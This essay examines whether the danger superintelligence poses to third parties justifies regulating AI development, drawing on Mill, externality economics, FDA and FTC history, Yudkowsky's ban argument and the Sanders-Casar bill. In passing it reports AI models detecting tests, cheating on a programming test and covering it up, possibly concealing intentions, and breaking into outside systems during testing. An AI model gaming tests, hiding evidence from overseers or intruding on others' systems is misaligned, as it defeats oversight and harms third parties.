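# Whether existential risk justifies regulating AI development beyond consumer-protection rules

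## Why the law treats harm to buyers and harm to others differently

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several frontier developers have said they intend to. Frontier developers are the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some researchers and some leaders of these companies believe that superintelligence would bring an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. Others think the danger is remote or imaginary. The policy dispute is over what, if anything, the state should do about the development of such systems. Development includes training, testing and internal use, all of which can happen before a company sells anything. Some people want a ban.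 Others want binding safety rules for the largest developers, or a legal duty to pay for harm, backed by insurance. Still others want no new controls on development and would rely on existing law and rules on particular uses.

Most countries have consumer-protection rules, which protect the buyers and users of a product from deception, unfair practices and unsafe goods. Much of that law assumes that buyers can look after themselves once they know what they are buying. But someone who breathes smoke from a factory across the road has bought nothing and had no chance to refuse. That person is a third party, meaning someone affected by a product or its development who does not make, sell, buy or use it. Many people who would never let the state forbid an adult to climb mountains are content for it to regulate the factory. A catastrophe from superintelligence would harm people who had bought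 nothing from its maker as well as those who had, and the question is whether the reasoning about the factory also applies to AI development.

### Mill's principle and what consent does

The standard statement of the distinction is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may coerce an adult only "to prevent harm to others"; a person's own good, physical or moral, is never enough. Friends may plead with a man who is drinking himself to death, but the law may not force him to stop. If a court has already convicted him of violence while drunk, however, Mill would let the law punish him merely for getting drunk again, because his drinking now endangers others.

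Mill based this argument on utility rather than abstract rights. His reason for respecting a voluntary choice is nearly empirical, since choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable, or at least endurable. The choice provides no such evidence when the harm falls on someone else. A factory owner's decision to burn coal is good evidence of what the coal is worth to the owner, but none of how much the smoke harms the neighbors.

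Consent can bring a harm to others within Mill's protected sphere, which includes conduct that affects other people with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". For a purchase, this means roughly four conditions: the buyer must be an adult, know about the risk, not be forced to buy, and be able to refuse. Mill excluded children, as well as whole peoples he called barbarians. Being able to refuse is different from not being forced, since nobody threatens a family living downwind of a factory, yet the family cannot refuse the smoke. If a product injures a buyer when all four conditions hold, the buyer took a risk they were entitled to take. If any condition fails, the buyer has grounds for complaint.

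Mill made two points that people who quote him against regulation tend to leave out. He thought harm to others could justify control, but that the state should hold off if control would do more damage than it prevented. He also thought the state could act before anyone was injured. If people bought poisons only to commit murder, he argued, a ban on making them would be right. Because poisons also have honest uses, he preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a medical certificate for every sale as too great a burden on legitimate users. He distrusted preventive powers in general, because an official can describe almost any freedom as an aid to some crime. Mill's argument therefore supports ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a firm must meet before harm occurs, such as licences,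 audits, safety plans or bans, but it also gives a reason to keep such regulation narrow.

### The neighbour who is missing from the price

Economists make the same distinction using the concept of an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the price does not reflect.

Suppose a buyer values a product at 100, and the seller charges 60, which is what it costs to make. The buyer knows the product sometimes injures its user and puts the expected injury at 30. Expected injury is probability times size, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury worth 30,000 comes to 30. The purchase is still sensible despite the danger, because it leaves a gain of 100 − 60 − 30 = 10. A government that banned the product for the buyer's own good would destroy that gain.

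If the product also exposes a neighbour to 25 of expected harm, the buyer still buys, because the buyer's own gain is unchanged. But the people involved are now worse off by 15 overall, since 100 − 60 − 30 − 25 = −15. This loss arises even though nobody has lied or miscalculated, because the buyer makes the decision but does not bear the neighbour's harm.

The obvious remedy is to charge the buyer for the neighbour's risk. With a charge of 25 on top of the price and the risk of injury, the product costs the buyer 115, and the sale does not happen. If the neighbour's risk had been only 5, a charge of 5 would have left the buyer a gain of 5, and the buyer would rightly have gone ahead. An externality is therefore a reason to include the missing cost in the buyer's decision. It is a reason for prohibition only where the full cost exceeds the full benefit or no workable charge exists. Two neighbours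 might even manage without the state, because the one at risk would pay up to 25 to stop a purchase that the other would give up for anything over 10. Thousands of strangers, each facing a small chance of harm from a product they have never heard of, could not strike that bargain.

### Why states protect buyers from their own purchases

A strict reading of Mill would limit the law on products that endanger only their users to little more than requiring labels. Every modern state goes further, and defenders of these stricter laws give several reasons.

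Hidden information is the least contested of them. Suppose the example again has no neighbour, but the buyer believes the expected injury is 30 when it is really 45.

| | Buyer alone | Neighbour at risk | Danger understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Price (full cost) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Injury the buyer expects | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| True expected injury to the buyer | 30 | 30 | 45 |
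| Expected harm to the neighbour | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Gain as the buyer sees it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| True gain, counting everyone | 10 | −15 | −5 |

In every column the buyer sees a gain of 10 and buys. If the seller has understated the danger, a truthful label prevents the loss, because a buyer who learns the real figure won't buy. A label protects the neighbour much less. Learning about the neighbour's loss of 25 may trouble the buyer's conscience, but it doesn't change the buyer's own costs and benefits. Disclosure can therefore achieve a lot in consumer law but fairly little in pollution control.

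Libertarians mostly accept warning labels, and Mill remarked that a buyer cannot want to be unaware that a substance is poisonous. They add that sellers have their own reasons to be careful. Milton and Rose Friedman's *Free to Choose* (1980) quotes the harm principle in its opening pages. It also endorses the observation that American meat packers learned early that they would lose money if they poisoned customers who could shop elsewhere.

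A second reason is that some buyers who have the facts still err in ways a seller can predict, such as by playing down small chances of disaster or costs that come years later. Libertarians reply that officials have the same weaknesses and less motive to correct them, since they do not pay for other people's bad purchases. In Mill's version, a bystander may drag a man back from a bridge that will certainly give way if there is no time to shout, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, only the man can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk, so the bystander should only warn him.

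There is little dispute in principle about children, since Mill exempts them. People disagree about how far to restrict adults' choices to keep children safe. Mill opposed limiting the number of beer houses because he thought such limits suited only a society that openly treats its workers as children.

Addiction is a harder case for libertarians, because a choice made today can damage the ability to choose tomorrow. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because respect for liberty gives no reason to let a person sign all of it away. That argument could easily extend to a drug that takes over its user's will, but Mill did not apply it to alcohol, and he regarded a tax designed to deter drinking as a weaker form of prohibition. Libertarians usually agree with him, arguing that most users of habit-forming products still make choices and many of them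 stop. But Mill conceded that alcohol dealers profit from excess, and that this interest justified restrictions on them that would otherwise have infringed liberty. That concession matters more for a product whose maker can tune it to hold the user's attention than it did for alcohol.

### Milton Friedman's case against drug approval

Medicine is the hardest example for these replies. In 1937 an American chemist dissolved a new drug, sulfanilamide, in a solvent that killed 107 patients. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to have each new drug approved as safe by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it across state lines. The FDA had 180 days to decide. In 1961 and 1962 reports reached the United States that European mothers who had taken thalidomide during pregnancy had given birth to deformed babies. Congress then amended the law to require companies to prove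 that a drug was both safe and effective, and removed the FDA's deadline.

Friedman and Friedman accept the system's aims but tell this history to argue that it does more harm than good. They object that the public also needs new drugs soon, and that "Safety and caution in one direction can mean death in another." Milton Friedman had made the argument in *Newsweek* in January 1973, when the economist Sam Peltzman had just finished a study of the 1962 amendments. *Trends* (1973), a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that Peltzman counted the benefit of averting a typical disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing. It doubts that the FDA could produce an equally good study showing a net benefit.

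Friedman also explained why the agency would err towards delay, in remarks reproduced on the economics site Econlib. An official who rejects a drug that would have saved millions of lives suffers nothing, because nobody will ever know whose lives they were. An official who approves another thalidomide faces public reproach and may lose the job. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a page on a website critical of the agency, describes these as two types of error, allowing a harmful drug and disallowing a beneficial one. It adds that, as an exception, officials faced some pressure for withholding drugs from AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal.

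The journalist Morton Mintz, in *What the media left out in their obit on Milton Friedman*, argued that it made no sense to speak of the "consumer sovereignty" of the mothers who took thalidomide, because neither they nor the doctors who prescribed it suspected the danger. This is a strong reply to the idea that informed buyers can protect themselves. A label can include only what somebody already knows, so somebody has to test a new drug first.

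The thalidomide case is weaker as a reply to Peltzman, because he and Mintz were arguing about different laws. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 safety rule, apart from limited amounts that physicians gave out experimentally. Peltzman was criticizing what Congress added in 1962. A reader can accept both Mintz's point about testing for safety and Peltzman's about the harm done by further delay. The case is also a less pure example of consumer protection than either side suggested. Thousands of children suffered the worst injuries, though they had neither bought the drug nor agreed to take it, and even Mill held that people are not free to do as they like when they act for someone else.

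### The American test for an unfair practice

American consumer law includes a test that takes the buyer's choice into account. Since 1938 federal law has forbidden "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, enforces the ban. Unfairness is harder to recognise than deception, and in the 1970s the agency began to apply the word to conduct it thought contrary to public policy in general. A later speech at the FTC described this as a misuse that caused consternation in Congress. In response to questions from two senators, the Federal Trade Commission (1980) set out a narrower test, and in 1994 Congress wrote a version of it into the statute, at section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions.

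First, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury is usually financial, though unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. In its 1980 statement, the FTC ruled out "trivial or merely speculative harms" and offence to people's tastes. But it said that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm, even if no injury has happened yet.

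Second, the injury must be one "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves". The FTC explained that it normally expects buyers to compare products and avoid bad ones, and that it steps in when a seller obstructs them. Its examples closely match Mill's conditions for consent. Some sellers withheld facts that buyers needed to compare products, such as the octane rating of petrol. Some used a kind of force, as when servicemen took apart a household's furnace and refused to reassemble it until the owner agreed to buy parts or services. Others sold sham cures to people seriously ill with cancer, who were in no state to resist. The word "reasonably" matters because a buyer could in theory avoid nearly any injury by hiring an expert to test the product, which the FTC does not require.

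Third, benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury. For example, a seller who leaves out complex technical data makes products harder to compare but may also charge less. The FTC committed to considering the net effect, including the burdens a remedy would place on society through paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. The statute also lets the agency treat established public policy as evidence but bars it from using policy as the primary basis for a finding, as it had done in the 1970s.

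In the worked example, the buyer who knows about the 30 of expected injury could have avoided it by not buying, so the sale is fair however dangerous the product. The buyer whom the seller misled about the 45 could not have avoided it, and has a case. The neighbour had no way to avoid the 25, but fits the test badly because the test weighs injury to consumers against benefits to consumers. Even so, in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Accusearch, a company that sold people's telephone records without their knowledge, although the victims had bought nothing from it. But by 1980 the agency had turned down a petition for fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans, on the ground that other bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. Chemists had by then linked those gases to damage to the ozone layer, which also protects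 people who don't buy aerosols.

The emphasis on choice has lasted. Herrine writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that for four decades officials of both American parties saw informed choice as the purpose of consumer protection, and that for a few years afterward regulators also cited privacy, unjust inequality and the protection of the vulnerable. Even these wider aims mostly concern how companies treat the people they deal with.

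### What consumer rules now require of AI products

Existing laws already bind AI companies. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, a blog essay by Willems from September 2026, lists copyright, defamation, consumer protection, criminal law and negligence among them, and quotes the FTC: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. States enacted almost 150 of them. Some of the new laws protect people who never used the product. Nearly every state, for example, now restricts what people can do with a finished system by prohibiting sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people who did not agree to them.

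California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is an ordinary consumer law applied to a new product, the companion chatbot, which simulates friendship or romance. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. It must maintain a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These rules address hidden information, children's use and compulsive use, three of the classic reasons for protecting buyers from their own purchases.

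The European Union relies more on liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the new rules, software is a product, and this includes AI systems. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. Any injured individual can sue, including bystanders who did not buy the product.

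### Danger before any sale

All these rules are written for products in use. California's duties apply to companies that make a chatbot available to users. The FTC ordinarily begins proceedings when it has reason to believe that a firm "has been or is using" an unfair practice. After a hearing, it can order the firm to stop, and the firm faces fines if it disobeys. Under the European directive, a maker escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Whether a developer puts its own model into service by using it privately is open to argument.

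A frontier developer has a model long before it can sell it. Training can take months, and the company then tests the model and often uses it internally, for instance to write the software for its successor. Before release, a thief could copy the model, or the model could act on computers outside the company, as happened in 2026 when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The people injured by such an event may have no dealings with the developer, so they cannot protect themselves by reading a label or declining to buy. Customers cannot punish the developer by going elsewhere, because the product is not yet on sale.

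Lawmakers have focused mostly on the later stages. Curl and Rozenshtein survey everyone from chip makers to end users, but they consider only the harms of using AI. They set aside the harms of creating it, and give environmental damage and the use of copyrighted material as examples. An accident during training or testing is also a harm of creating AI, and a more alarming one.

Mill's harm principle applies whether or not anything is sold. Its test is whether conduct endangers people who have not agreed to it, and a training run could meet that test as easily as a finished product. Older branches of law do not require a sale either. For example, breaking into someone else's computers can be a crime whether or not the intruder has anything to sell. A negligence suit, however, still requires a living plaintiff, either the injured person or their heirs.

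## The case for banning superintelligence as a danger to people who never bought it

Mill's test could apply to a training run, but Mill would still have asked how much control was enough and whether it did more good than harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, thinks only a worldwide ban is enough. He grew up on libertarian ideas and still thinks adults may buy dangerous things if they know what they are buying. But he argues that this freedom does not extend to superintelligence, because it would kill people who had no part in the purchase. He made this argument in April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), shortly after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

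### How far away a product can kill

Yudkowsky sorts products by how far their harm reaches. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk and accept it, he considers that "by strong default" a matter between them and the company. If it might kill someone standing near the customer, as cigarette smoke might, he would leave it to regional law, since cities and countries can try different rules and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, governments have to deal with it through negotiations and treaties. He puts superintelligence in this last group.

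The remark about deciding where to live matters because moving away can give people some of the protection that a customer gets by refusing to buy. A non-smoker, for example, can move to a town that forbids smoking in bars. Moving is a poor substitute, because it is expensive and the family downwind of the factory may not be able to afford it. But nobody can move away from a machine that kills everywhere, and Yudkowsky adds that hiding in the woods would not help either.

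His essay does not set out the argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. (Moral) The state should normally leave alone a product that endangers only informed and willing customers.
2. (Moral) When a product endangers people who have not accepted the risk, the law may restrict it, and the law should reach as far as the danger does.
3. (Empirical) If companies keep making AI more capable, someone will eventually build superintelligence.
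4. (Empirical) Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and the first serious failure could kill everyone, wherever the developer is.
5. (Empirical) Stopping one person, company or country would not prevent this, because others would carry on.
6. (Empirical) Governments could enforce a worldwide ban without controlling the daily lives of ordinary people.
7. (Moral) Governments may threaten predictable force, and use it if they have to, to stop someone from killing everyone.

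Therefore governments should agree to ban the development of superintelligence and should enforce the ban everywhere.

A reader who would let the state regulate the factory has already accepted most of the moral case for a ban. But the list leaves out the question of how likely the deaths must be to justify one. Yudkowsky can skip this question because he expects attempts to control a superintelligence to fail. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% needs a further premise about how much risk is too much.

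The case therefore depends mostly on the claim that developers could not control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky starts from how they make these systems. They write a fairly small program, which then adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and no human decides what each number does. Methods that control a weaker system may fail on a stronger one. Engineers normally find such failures by trial and error, but they might not get a second try with a superintelligence, which might also hide its intentions until it was too late. He points out that current models often notice when someone is testing them, and that some have cheated on a programming test and then cleaned up the evidence. He acknowledges that these models are not deadly on the scale he fears. Their behavior makes concealment by a stronger system more plausible, but it doesn't show that every attempt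 at control would fail.

### Why a national ban would not save the nation

If every country except Iceland banned the data centres that companies use to build advanced AI, Yudkowsky thinks a company could still build superintelligence in Iceland, and that it would kill people in all the countries with bans. A ban would not even protect a country from losing jobs to AI in the years before that.

He thinks removing particular people or companies would achieve just as little. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies, and those companies would buy the chips Google would have used, since Nvidia already sells every AI chip it can supply.

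Yudkowsky contrasts a national ban on superintelligence with campaigns against coal. Stopping one power plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air and a slightly cooler world. Carbon dioxide also harms people on the other side of the planet, so distance alone can't explain why a national ban on superintelligence would fail. But the harm from superintelligence would come all at once, as soon as any developer succeeded. If the world stopped 5% of AI research, he writes, everyone would die slightly later, rather than 5% fewer people dying. The delay would be shorter than 5%, because twenty teams working side by side don't finish twenty times sooner than one.

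Even in this example, a ban could cause some delay. American companies do far more than 5% of frontier research, so an American ban would presumably cause a longer one, which governments could use to negotiate a treaty. A national ban could therefore be worth considering even if it could not protect the country by itself. It would be much less useful if developers elsewhere caught up quickly.

When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky what he thought of it, he told them that a machine in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He doesn't name the proposal, but Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had introduced a bill of this kind in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law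 to protect the public from AI.

### Lawful force and private violence

A ban rests on force, as Yudkowsky openly acknowledges. He cites the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that someone who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses to pay the fine, and then tries to escape from jail will end up shot. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it leaves out something that matters to most people. In a well-run country, they can learn the rules and avoid the force behind them, for example by paying their taxes. He wants the force behind a ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People can't plan around private attackers in the same way, because they don't know how many there are or what will provoke them.

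He also rejects private violence because it would not work. An attack on Altman would leave every AI company running and lose the movement public sympathy. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails however certain the parents are of the diagnosis. He is answering critics who say that anyone who really believed in extinction would resort to violence. An attack would gain such a person nothing, whatever they estimate the risk to be.

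A commenter on the essay objected that predictable force and state force are different things. Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking the rules, and plenty of modern governments use force capriciously. Yudkowsky limits his claim to states that function well, but a worldwide ban would also depend on states that function badly.

A country that defies the treaty is a harder case. Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear weapons, stealing chips and building a data centre that nobody can monitor. He would have the other powers warn it bluntly, because wars have started when a leader misread a polite warning, and then destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, since it would know the consequences. But the people who live near the data centre, and anyone within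 range of a retaliation, are third parties too. If control has to do more good than harm, as Mill held, the strike is right only if the data centre is more dangerous than the war that might follow, which depends on how likely extinction is.

### How high the bar should be

Many people who accept all this in principle still worry about giving governments such power. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reply on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* They agree that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but they think superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar".

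They reply that governments already ban dangerous technology such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not bring totalitarianism. Closing one research programme, they argue, would greatly affect the AI industry but hardly anyone else. They also think a ban would be fairly easy to police at present, because a cutting-edge system needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Yudkowsky's institute has drafted a treaty that would gather those chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The ban would apply to governments as well as companies.

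The claim about policing may not stay true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years. They answer that humanity need not let them improve. But a ban on such improvements would limit what computer scientists may study, and it could hold back chips that people also want for purposes unrelated to superintelligence. A libertarian could accept supervised data centres and still object to these limits.

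The nuclear precedent is also good evidence that arms control can work without tyranny, but much weaker evidence that it can stop every country. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. They were wrong, because treaties greatly slowed the spread without one. Even so, nine countries now have the bomb, and by Yudkowsky's account a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

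### A ban that could end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern machine learning. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably and strong public support for building it.

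Each condition responds to a different part of the argument for a ban. A scientific consensus would answer the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Public support would address the lack of consent. A vote is the usual way for a society to accept a risk that its members can't take separately, such as a dam above a town, but it isn't the individual consent that Mill had in mind, because a majority can vote for a risk that the minority refuses. The Statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree, and if the danger is to everyone on Earth, a majority in the United States is not enough.

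A permanent ban needs a stronger premise, either that nobody will ever learn to control superintelligence or that it would not be worth having even under control. Yudkowsky's argument supports neither. He says humanity does not currently know how to build superintelligence safely, and he and Soares oppose building it "at least in anything like today's world". Their reasoning therefore supports a temporary ban, although they don't specify what evidence would justify lifting it.

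In practice, permanent and conditional bans could look alike, because legislatures can repeal permanent laws and a conditional ban could last for generations if a few respected scientists kept rejecting the consensus. But under a conditional ban, developers know what they would have to show to end it, and they have a reason to fund research on control.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

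On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) gave recent break-ins by AI agents as a reason. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if a system exceeded what their safeguards could handle. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". That comparison understates the case for a ban, because food-truck inspections mostly protect customers, while superintelligence could also endanger people who never bought it.

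The sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the Senate on 23 September, as S. 5493, and in the House the next day, as H.R. 10538. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

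The bill would forbid anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also ban AI with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

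A separate part of the bill covers advanced AI, meaning any system that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 12 days to do that many. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that a new official, the secretary of artificial intelligence, would adjust the threshold every year. As soon as the bill became law, companies would have to stop training, modifying and fine-tuning these systems, and they could not deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

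From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing the result. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

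The penalties are far heavier than those of consumer law. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. Other offenders could face a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter, assets and intellectual property, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

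In September, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, then urged her party to take up the pause, the regulation and the ban. Both bills were still in committee then. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who could veto them, has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

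### Where the bill and the argument part

The bill goes beyond Yudkowsky's argument most clearly by making the ban permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the bill, was more cautious. Speaking for himself, he told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

It also covers systems outside the argument, which is about machines that nobody can control and that could kill everyone. A system could outperform most people at most mental tasks and still follow instructions. Mill's principle would support a law against a system that helps a terrorist design a biological weapon, because it endangers third parties, but the reason would be the terrorist's intentions, not the machine's. The charters go further. After the pause, a company would need approval for every large model, including those that put only their own users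 at risk. That is close to the drug approval system that Milton Friedman attacked, and his warning about officials who prefer delay would apply.

Yudkowsky would defend some of this as a safety margin. He wants governments to stop AI from becoming more capable well before it reaches superintelligence, at a line drawn "sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows where the danger begins. The ban on precursors is conservative but not very sharp, since many existing models can deceive people to some degree and a developer often can't tell what a model can do until after training it. If lawful force has to be predictable and avoidable, people who face 20 years in prison need to know beforehand which acts carry that sentence. The limit of 10^25 operations is more predictable, because an engineer can calculate the figure before a training run starts.

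In other respects the bill does less than the argument requires. Yudkowsky wants AI to stop becoming more capable, but the bill would let companies with charters resume that work after the pause and build stronger systems until they reached the prohibited kind. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same abilities with fewer operations than the threshold, the pause would also not cover that system unless the secretary had already lowered the threshold.

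The bill's most serious shortfall is that it would be only an American law. A company in another country could carry on, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning that would endanger Americans as much as anyone else. To address this, the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere and to use export controls in the meantime. Sanders has compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home until such an agreement exists. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their ban. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

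## The case for binding safety rules on the largest developers

When a factory endangers its neighbours, the state usually makes it install filters, keep records and let inspectors in rather than close. Supporters of binding safety rules would treat the largest frontier developers similarly. They agree with Yudkowsky that danger to third parties justifies control over development, but think precautions could reduce the danger enough to make development worthwhile.

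Suppose a new model is worth 50 to its developer and customers but puts 80 of expected harm on strangers, and a precaution costing 10 would cut that harm to 5. Without regulation, the developer skips the precaution, because it would pay the 10 and strangers would get the benefit, and the result is a net loss of 30 (50 − 80). A ban brings the total to zero, while a rule requiring the precaution brings it to a gain of 35 (50 − 10 − 5). But if the precaution cuts the harm only to 60, the rule leaves a loss of 20 (50 − 10 − 60) and a ban is better. With these figures, the rule is better than a ban as long as the remaining harm is below 40. Nobody has measured how much any precaution reduces the risk of extinction, so people who share a moral premise can still want different laws.

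### The early case for frontier regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gives three detailed reasons why the most capable models need rules of their own. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may miss them even after training. Once the public is using a model, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. An informed buyer could not solve any of these problems. The first can arise before a model is on sale, and so can the third if somebody steals the model.

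In their paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty to give regulators information about development, and a way to make companies comply. At a minimum, developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the results, and monitor it after release. For enforcement, they considered a supervisory authority with power to punish companies, or licences to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute and suggested starting with models that used a very large amount of computing power, as most later laws do.

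A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave three reasons for not leaving safety to the companies. The first is that market incentives push developers to underinvest in safety, especially if they believe the winner of a race will take everything. The second is that frontier AI creates negative externalities, some of which could cost more than a developer can pay. The third is that a technology likely to transform society should be subject to democratic decisions.

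The first two reasons overlap, since companies underinvest in safety partly because other people bear much of the harm. The democratic reason would apply even if AI harmed nobody. A libertarian who accepts the factory rules could reject it, because plenty of inventions have transformed society without a vote and Mill's principle allows restrictions only to prevent harm. The democratic reason is stronger when combined with the other two, because if a project endangers people who can't individually refuse, a vote is at least some substitute for their consent.

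Schuett and colleagues also considered how detailed the rules should be. A specific rule, such as a prescribed test for dangerous abilities, is easy to enforce but soon goes out of date. A principle, such as a duty to develop systems safely, lasts longer but leaves companies unsure what to do. They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how companies follow them, and moving towards specific rules as officials learn more. This approach assumes that developers know more than regulators about how to make models safe, but that regulators can still judge whether a company has done enough.

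### What each instrument does

When a company publishes its safety plan, employees can check whether managers are following it, legislators can compare it with other companies' plans, and a government lawyer can seek a fine if the law makes the plan binding. A plan can also cover training and internal use, so it can take effect long before a sale. But like a warning label, it gives customers no financial reason to refuse the product, because the price still leaves out the risk to strangers. A company writing its own plan can also promise very little.

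Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but a small failure can warn of a larger one. A developer that loses control of a model during testing has good reason to keep quiet, although every other developer could learn from the event. A duty to report gives outsiders that information, but they get it before the model is sold only if the duty covers models still inside the company. Outside audits check whether a company follows its safety plan, since it can claim to when it doesn't. An auditor who checks compliance won't necessarily judge whether the plan is any good, so some proposals add a separate assessment of that.

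Pre-deployment tests can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but by then the model already exists. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills.

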